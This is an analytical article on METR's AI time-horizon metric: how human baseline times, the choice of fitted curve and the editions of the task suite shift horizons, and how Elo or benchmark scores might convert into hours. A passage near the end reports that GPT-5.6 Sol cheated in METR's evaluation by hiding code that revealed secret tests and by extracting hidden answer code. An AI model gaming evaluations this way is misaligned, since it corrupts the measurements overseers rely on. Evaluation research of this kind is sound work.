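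This may help explain why models' success rates drop abruptly between the employees' and the contractors' tasks. It may also be one reason why Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models.

METR got 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks. It had none for 21 tasks and relied on its researchers' estimates for those, while the other 76 averaged nearly four successes each. The estimates draw on similar tasks that people have completed and on quality checks in which someone did the task under looser conditions. About 12% of the original suite had only an estimate, compared with 29% of the larger suite, or about 66 of its 228 tasks.

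### Averages, failures and faster people

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original study's lead researchers wrote that other conventions for counting human time could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

The choice of average alone accounts for a factor of that size. METR uses the geometric mean because successful times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts models' success better than the arithmetic mean, which would make tasks about 25% longer on average. In log-normal data, a 25% difference between the two means implies that about two thirds of the times lie within a factor of two of the typical time. With four successes per task, chance alone then makes each task's length uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. These errors largely cancel over many tasks, and METR's results barely changed when it added random noise of this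 kind to its task lengths.

Making every task 25% longer would change only a conversion's offset, raising it by 0.32 doublings, or 39 Elo points at 120 points per doubling.

Failed attempts are harder to deal with. Suppose two people finish a task, in two hours and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR drops the failure and puts the task at 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Survival analysis, the usual statistical method for unfinished observations, would treat the failure as evidence that the third person needed more than eight hours. Even if that person had been about to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be four hours.

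METR agrees in a note that counting failures this way would lengthen tasks, but gives no figure. It discards failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or missing expertise. Kwa and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. Counting failures would therefore lengthen long tasks more than short ones, changing the slope of a conversion as well as its offset.

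Faster people would shorten the tasks. The note mentions top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, again without a figure. Kwa and colleagues did measure how much familiarity with a project helps. They gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
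|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

The contractor's solution to issue 8 also needed changes before METR could have used it. At 120 Elo points per doubling, a factor of 5 equals about 280 points and a factor of 18 about 500, so the choice between insiders and newcomers matters far more than the choice of average.

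The differences in the last column vary much less than the ratios. That would make sense if a newcomer needed a fairly fixed time, perhaps 80 minutes, to get to know the code. A task that takes a newcomer 90 minutes would then take an insider ten minutes, but one that takes a newcomer ten hours would still take an insider almost nine. Four issues are too few to settle this, and METR designed its ordinary tasks to need little knowledge of a project. Witkin expects the opposite pattern, in which experts save the most time on long tasks because very short ones can't get much shorter. Either pattern would change the slope.

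The models' results on these issues matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which gives METR a reason to use newcomers as its baseline. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files, and the models failed it in all of about 30 runs. But the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools and had trouble with the wider context of the code.

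When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source software, they found a timing error that mostly affected short tasks. The benchmark's task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. But they took between two and three hours on two tasks estimated at one to four hours.

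With these estimates, weaker models get horizons that are far too short:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

The time horizons of Claude 3 Opus and o1 are 2.6 doublings apart on METR's tasks and 5.9 apart on SWE-bench Verified. If o1's Elo rating were 150 points higher than Claude 3 Opus's, the conversion would be 58 points per doubling on METR's tasks and 25 on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks also differ, so the estimates of human time may not explain the whole gap.

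### Long tasks without a timed person

Kwa and colleagues calculated that if all horizons were half as long, month-long tasks would become feasible only 0.6 years later than they had projected. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years. They also argued that their main conclusion would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. An error that large matters more when converting Elo into hours, because it equals 3.3 doublings, or about 400 Elo points at 120 points per doubling.

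An error that affects only long tasks also distorts the trend. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another, rated 150 Elo points higher, has a horizon of eight hours. The slope of the conversion is then 50 points per doubling of the horizon. If tasks estimated at about eight hours really take people only four, the second model's horizon is four hours and the slope is 75.

METR has the least evidence for these long tasks. When it released the larger suite, METR (2026) reported that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that if METR consistently over- or underestimates the length of long tasks, it may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Newsroom America describes the human times for the long tasks added in November 2026 as estimates.

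*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains how METR got the human time for one of the long tasks, which the contributor wrote. No baseliner completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had to recruit. METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest but distrusts the incentive, and notes that METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

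The contributor also criticises the timed tasks, because METR mostly stopped baseliners after eight hours. Suppose one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with all times equally likely. If METR counts only those who finish within eight hours, the geometric mean is about four hours for both tasks. Without the cut-off, the means would be 4.8 and 38 hours. Timed tasks would therefore look too short, while estimated tasks, which tend to be harder, could look too long. Together, the two errors would stretch the top of the scale and make recent progress look too fast.

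When the contributor removed all the tasks with estimated times and repeated the analysis, the trend hardly changed. This is good evidence that the estimates did little harm in early 2025. One likely reason is that models then failed most of these tasks, so the tasks' exact lengths had little effect on the fitted curves. Models now complete many tasks of eight hours or more, so errors in the estimates can affect the curves more.

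Timing more human attempts would help, but it is expensive. In a reply to the contributor, a METR researcher wrote that baselining had already cost over $150,000. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour attempt costs $4,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts fail, four successes on a single week-long task cost about $32,000.

### The baseliners' own horizon

Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method to the baseliners' own successes and failures and estimated their 50% horizon at about 1.5 hours. The fit in Hilton's post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* has an intercept of 2.55 and a slope of −0.39 per doubling of task duration, so the horizon is 2^(2.55/0.39), or about 93 minutes. GPT-5 passed this level in August 2025 with a horizon of more than two hours.

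METR doesn't accept that its baseliners' real horizon is as short as 1.5 hours. It paid them for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a horizon of about eight hours. It blames the difference on people who quit early to earn more elsewhere, or who got a task outside their expertise. The difference between 1.5 and eight hours is 2.4 doublings, or about 290 rating points at 120 per doubling. Placing a skilled person on a rating scale would involve that much uncertainty, before adding any uncertainty in the ratings themselves.

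*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should compare models with these human data, despite their faults, rather than with a fixed 50% threshold that no human data support. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer and harder, so a model could match people at every length and still never reach 50% success on very long tasks. A month-long task on METR's scale might be closer to proving a difficult theorem than to a long series of routine steps. If the baseliners' curve continued to that length, they would succeed about 3% of the time.

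Witkin's criticism leads to a different conclusion. At work, people mostly attempt tasks that they and their employers expect them to finish, while METR's baseliners sometimes got tasks that only loosely matched their skills. This supports METR's view that the baseliners' failure rate is too high, but it also suggests that the successful times, which METR uses for every horizon it publishes, are too long. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph "cannot be saved". A sample of people from METR's own circles can't show how long software engineers in general need, but it can still put tasks of one minute, one hour and one day in the right order and roughly the right distance apart.

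### A horizon where the curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes another kind of horizon: the longest task length up to which a model is more reliable than the baseliners. With a and b again standing for a curve's intercept and steepness, the two success curves cross where

log₂ t = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks of up to about 7.3 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

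Claude Opus 4.5 gets this result because its curve is almost parallel to the human one, with a steepness of 0.40 compared with 0.38. The intercepts differ by about 0.76, and dividing that by the 0.02 difference in steepness puts the crossing 38 doublings above one minute. If the model's steepness were 0.41 and its 50% horizon the same, the crossing would fall to roughly 260 million minutes, about a thousandth as long. The post warns against reading much into the exact figure.

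It then tests a stronger group of baseliners, who complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22% and do as well as the real ones on one-minute tasks. The human curve becomes flatter, with a steepness of 0.25, and crosses Claude's at 35.9 minutes. The success rates below follow from the rounded slopes and horizons:

| Task length | Actual baseliners | Stronger baseliners (assumed) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
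|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 56% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

On hour-long tasks, the stronger baseliners lead by only two percentage points, but that is enough to move the crossing from hundreds of thousands of years to about half an hour. The order of the models changes as well. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crosses the stronger baseliners' curve at 39.4 minutes, slightly later than Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own horizon for Claude, 4 hours 49 minutes in the original suite, is the same in both cases because its calculation excludes human failures.

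The crossing horizon is a sensible thing to measure, but it depends most heavily on the failure rates, which METR trusts least. It is also a poor target for converting ratings. Up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon, and it becomes infinite once a model's curve is as flat as the human one. A formula with a fixed number of rating points per doubling can't give an infinite horizon for a finite rating.

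### When skilled people stop working without AI

METR needs people who will work for hours without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. It ran into this problem in its studies of developer productivity, in which experienced open-source programmers bring tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one. In the study from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

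METR (2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, but the interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect because of who and what was missing:

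- More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks.
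- Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers can apparently tell to some extent where AI will help, so the tasks they hold back are probably ones where it would save a lot of time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method of these trials "now unreliable".

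These studies timed people on their own projects, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens to METR's baseliners. But baseliners also have to work without AI, and they earn $50 to $100 an hour, less than the $150 paid in the first developer study. People who still accept such work may be those who gain least from AI, and they might be faster or slower than the earlier baseliners. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If programmers lose practice at working without AI, the same task will take them longer, and an unchanged model will get a longer horizon on newly timed tasks.

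METR could let baseliners use AI. If AI cut every time by 18%, all horizons would shrink by 18%, which equals 34 Elo points at 120 points per doubling. But the savings vary a lot, up to tenfold for the developer who avoided 20-hour issues, so the slope would change too. Human times would also fall with each new generation of AI tools. Once a model can do a task alone, a person using it spends most of their time writing the request and checking the answer.

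The times METR has already collected don't have this problem, because a task that took people an hour without AI in 2024 still has that time on record. The problem arises with new and longer tasks. METR could check for drift by asking new baseliners to repeat some old tasks and comparing the times. For its developer studies, it is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Both could also work for baselining.

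METR has also begun to estimate human effort without timing anyone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. To estimate the human work behind past improvements, it interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% of speed gained, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but if AI estimates replaced timed people more widely, a bias in one model could shift the human zero point for all the others, and there would be no timed attempts to reveal it.

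## How the task set and the fitted curve change a time horizon

Even if METR knew exactly how long every task takes people, a model's time horizon would still depend on which tasks METR includes and which curve it fits to the results. A fixed conversion from Elo ratings works only if each doubling of the horizon represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale and in every edition of the task suite. METR's editions of the suite and several re-analyses of its data provide a check on this.

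### Two editions of the suite

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite of 170 tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the larger suite of 228. To make the larger suite, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing their definitions, their human times or both. It usually did so because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or a model could score without doing the work. About 102 tasks are the same in both suites, fewer than half of the larger one.

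| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Larger suite (minutes) | Change in doublings | Change in Elo points, at 120 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 | −75 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 | −149 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 | +12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 | +28 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 | +44 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 | +76 |
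| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 | +18 |

The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell and those of the later models rose, which changes the slope of a conversion. Changing the slope alone doesn't fix the conversion, because GPT-5's horizon rose 55% and that of the stronger Opus 4.5 rose only 11%. The gap between those two models shrank from 1.07 doublings to 0.58. This didn't affect their Arena scores, so the number of rating points per doubling between them nearly doubled.

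Only one of the new estimates, 3.6 minutes for the November version of GPT-4, lies outside its old 95% confidence interval. This is only partly reassuring, because the intervals describe how much an estimate would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two editions share many tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than the intervals suggest.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, the switch moved o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Some of this is chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria. METR thinks these two were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. On the larger suite, METR ran three models under both programs,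 and each model's two horizons were almost the same.

The doubling time changed as well. For models released since 2023, it is 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the larger one. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it believes the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If the Elo ratings of the best models rose by half a point a day, a conversion fitted to the original suite would have about 82 points per doubling, and one fitted to the larger suite would have about 66.

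### A mistake in the fit and other possible curves

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. As METR explained later that month in a note on modelling assumptions, its program was supposed to find the curve that made the observed successes and failures most probable. But the program also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's steepness, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

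Flattening a curve tilts it around the middle of the data. A strong model's success rate falls to 50% only near the longest tasks, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and the horizon increases. A weak model's curve crosses 50% near the shortest tasks, so flattening it reduces the horizon. The mistake therefore widened the gap between strong and weak models' horizons. The figures in the table above date from January, before the correction.

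The effect is large because a small change in slope moves a strong model's crossing point a lot. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from its 80% point by 0.45 per doubling instead of 0.41, its horizon would be a little under 10 hours instead of 12.

METR found a case in which better results lowered a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts near-certain success, and a few such failures flatten the curve. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

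The note tries about ten other ways of getting from the results to a horizon. Some multiply the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carries some risk of failure. Others use curves with thicker tails, or simply average the success rates of tasks of similar length. The note also looks at the tasks themselves and at errors in their human times:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
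|---|---|---|
| A different curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Within 5–10% for most models; down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |
| No task longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Little change |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | Down roughly 30% for the strongest models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | Up roughly 20%, with 0% to 50% possible |

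The 40% drop comes almost entirely from a few tasks. METR has published the five machine-learning research tasks in the suite, each of which counts as eight hours of human work. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Without the published tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at optimisation problems. At 120 Elo points per doubling of the horizon, a few tasks can shift it by the equivalent of about 90 points.

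Errors in the human times lengthen the horizons of strong models. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks that appear longest are often those whose times are too high. To measure the effect, METR added more noise to the times, tracked the change in horizons, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The logistic fit for Opus 4.6 then gave 7 hours 38 minutes on the whole suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks. METR warns against relying heavily on these figures because the extrapolation extends into a range with no data.

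Nearly all these choices shorten the horizons of recent models and leave those of earlier models roughly unchanged. A conversion fitted to a different but equally defensible analysis would therefore need more rating points for each doubling of the horizon. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of two in either direction.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model gave the best predictions. Estimating a separate steepness for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

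### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their re-analysis of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They started from the version with one shared steepness and replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces:

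log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a is the model's ability, b is the shared steepness, and t is the human time. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI model and can take any form that never decreases as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic curve.

They also fitted a fuller version based on item response theory, in which each task's difficulty equals f(log₂ t) plus one random shift for the task's family and another for the task itself. This version also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one model on one task to end the same way. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so eight runs of a task give much less information than eight independent runs would.

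To test the fits, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with four measures and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new versions had better average scores than the straight line on all twelve combinations of measure and weighting. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance. For the strongest models, all three curves are nearly the same.

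The spline departs from the straight line for those six models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, f is almost flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 3. Outside that range, f is close to a straight line. The new horizons for several of the six models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings, and so is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At a constant 120 Elo points per doubling, each step should take about 400 points. Suppose instead, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 30 points per doubling in the flat stretch between 3 and 30 minutes and by 120 outside it. The first step then takes only about 100 points, while the second still takes about 400.

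For the first 100 points, the constant formula would give a horizon of 5.3 minutes instead of 30. An error in the zero point also distorts the horizon more in this range. If a rating is 20 points too high, the horizon comes out 59% too long at 30 points per doubling, compared with 12% at 120. The models in this range are mostly from the GPT-4 era, so they would sit at the lower end of any line fitted between Arena scores and horizons.

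The flat stretch doesn't seem to affect METR's published horizons much, though. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities from their item-response fit, which are log-odds and contain no minutes, and rescaled them with two constants:

horizon = 2^(u + v × ability)

They chose u and v to bring the results as close as possible to METR's horizons. The two series are almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). This match is closer than the one between METR's horizons and those that Nguyen and Fithian calculated with their own time conversion. If METR's horizons have a standard deviation of about 2.5 doublings, the results would typically differ from them by about 12%.

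They explain that a model's ability depends on its results on every task, while the flat stretch covers only part of the scale, so a straight line still gets the abilities about right. The error arises when the line is used to convert those abilities into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think METR may in effect be plotting ability, which they consider useful but wouldn't call a time horizon if f is bent.

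This result is encouraging for a conversion from Elo ratings in one respect, because it shows that two constants can be enough to turn log-odds into METR's numbers. But the abilities came from the same tasks and runs as the horizons, and the constants were fitted to the same numbers they reproduce. Arena scores come from different questions and from voters, and this result gives no reason to expect u and v to hold for a new task suite.

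### When other models' results enter a horizon

METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older horizons. This is an advantage over the Arena, but the fits that predict best lose it because they use the same steepness, b, for all models. Every model's results help determine b, and b affects every horizon. Calculated from the figures in METR's note, including other models' results in this way lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours 20 minutes, from the 12 hours METR gets by fitting it alone.

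Nguyen and Fithian's item-response fit pools even more, using the results of all 26 models to determine the difficulty of each task and the shape of f. If a new generation of models did unexpectedly badly on ten-minute tasks, f would rise there, and GPT-4's horizon could change even with no new runs of GPT-4.

The human times still fix the zero point, so adding models can bend the scale between tasks of known length but can't shift the whole scale up or down. Pooling the models matters most for those near the end of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

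### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

METR's curve also treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, instead used a two-parameter model from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. METR's curve has two parameters too, but its steepness varies by AI model, not by task. Moss modeled difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task.

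The random amounts turned out to be large. A sizable share of the tasks are as difficult for AI models as a typical task 22 times as long. A model's "80% horizon" can therefore mean either the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of tasks picked at random.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, and that half of all one-hour tasks are 2.5 log-odds units easier than the typical one and half are 2.5 units harder. The model succeeds on 98% of the easier tasks and 25% of the harder ones, so it completes only 61% of one-hour tasks overall. If its chance on the typical task is instead 50%, it succeeds on 92% of the easier tasks and 8% of the harder ones, and its overall rate is also 50%. Defining the horizon by success on the typical task or by average success across tasks therefore gives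 the same result for 50% horizons.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. A METR researcher replied below the post that METR's curve uses all the tasks of each length, so it is already closer to the random-task definition. Moss accepted that METR does not compute the horizon for typical tasks, but wasn't convinced that it computes the horizon for random tasks either.

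A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. He suspected that the difference came from the tasks that nobody had been timed on. Moss counted errors in METR's estimated times as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. This seems plausible, since the estimates are so noisy.

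The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are 4.7 doublings apart, or about 565 Elo points at 120 per doubling, so the target for a conversion to 80% horizons is much less certain than the target for 50% horizons. According to METR's January note, its two-parameter curve also can't fit the top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

Moss also tried four curves for how ability grows over time, and all of them fit the data about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with an accelerating curve. Moss considers the stated intervals too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

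### Other kinds of work

When METR applied its method outside software and related fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in the original fields, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to work from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. According to the January note, poor perception is one of the causes. At 120 Elo points per doubling, that gap is 640 to 800 points for the same model. The note also reports a horizon of only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on making coffee in the real world.

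In some fields, tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate, although price should be a decent guide to hours of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time also predicted AI success poorly across a wide range of economic tasks. Where the link is this weak, a small change in ability can greatly change the horizon in hours, as it does inside the flat stretch.

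Horizons can also differ within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of the company's own research tasks that its agents completed without help, sorted by the estimated hours of human work. Assuming that the log-odds fall in a straight line between the middles of the two time bands, these shares can be turned into rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
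| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Elo points per doubling of task length | 120 | 80 |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last three rows are a rough extrapolation from only two bands, and the 80% horizons lie well below the shortest tasks in the data. But these rows are consistent with Naam's complaint that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. On these figures, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 while the 80% horizon hardly changed, because the curve became flatter.

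The October horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes is also more than four doublings below the 40-hour working week that Faisal gives for the best models on METR's newest tasks. Some of the gap may come from how OpenAI estimated the human hours, and the agents in its offices may not all have been its strongest model. The type of work matters too, since the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

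### Above 16 hours

A task suite can measure a model's time horizon only if it includes tasks that the model usually fails. The suite of 228 tasks has no task longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In April, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

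When a model's horizon is longer than the longest task, it depends on the slope of the fitted curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of tasks that take about 20 hours. Its horizon would be 53 hours with a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, 84 hours with 0.41, the value for Opus 4.6, and 142 hours with 0.3. The task set has no tasks of those lengths to show which slope is right. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

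Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how it treated such runs, METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours (counting them as failures), 71 hours, or more than 270 hours (counting them as successes). The shortest and longest horizons are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 550 Elo points at 120 points per doubling.

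A rating conversion provides no basis for choosing among these three numbers, because Arena visitors vote on answers, and a model doesn't gain votes by finding the hidden tests of a METR task. If someone fitted a line through the Arena scores and horizons of a dozen models, the choice of figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could make the slope much steeper or much flatter.

METR has since measured later models differently. In September, it used five separate tasks to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to judge. METR (2026) describes this evaluation as preliminary.

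The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues produced the working-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra. The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which models did poorly. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but they also extend the scale into a range where nobody knows the shape of f. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty may not continue beyond a day, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal a bend. If difficulty barely rose between 20-hour and 40-hour tasks, a model's time horizon could double with almost no gain in ability, much as happened with GPT-4-era models between 2 and 30 minutes.

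## Studies that convert ability scores into human time

Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's horizons with two constants, but only from results on METR's own tasks. Epoch AI and several other groups have tried to estimate horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

### Epoch's regression on METR's horizons

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in the paper that chrisg777's notes summarise. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

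score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. WinoGrande, a set of short language puzzles, is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1 to set the scale's zero and unit.

They then took the models for which METR had published horizons, picked about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They kept the other 40% to check the result:

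horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula's output must be in minutes, since it gives 181 for GPT-5, whose horizon METR estimated at 138 minutes on its original suite. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so the horizon doubles about every 0.19 units.

Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85. chrisg777's notes list a test R² of 0.753, which may come from another version of the paper. R² is hard to translate into an error in hours, so the table applies the formula to eight of the published capabilities and compares the results with METR's horizons on the original suite.

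| Model | Capability | Formula (minutes) | METR (minutes) | Error in Elo points, at 120 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | −63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 4.9 | 6.4 | −47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 | 29 | −117 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | −72 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | −120 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 39 | +29 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | +24 |
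| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | +47 |

The typical error is about 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5. For these eight models that corresponds to an R² of 0.86, close to the published 0.85. With an R² of 0.753, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.8. The fit probably included some of these eight models, so the error may be larger for new ones.

The formula's errors also differ by developer. It gives horizons that are too short for every Claude model in the table and too long for all three OpenAI reasoning models. This fits the "Claudiness" that Epoch's researchers had noticed. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Differences in how long Epoch and METR let each model think may also contribute.

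Single benchmarks did worse than the combined score. Only 18 of the 38 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

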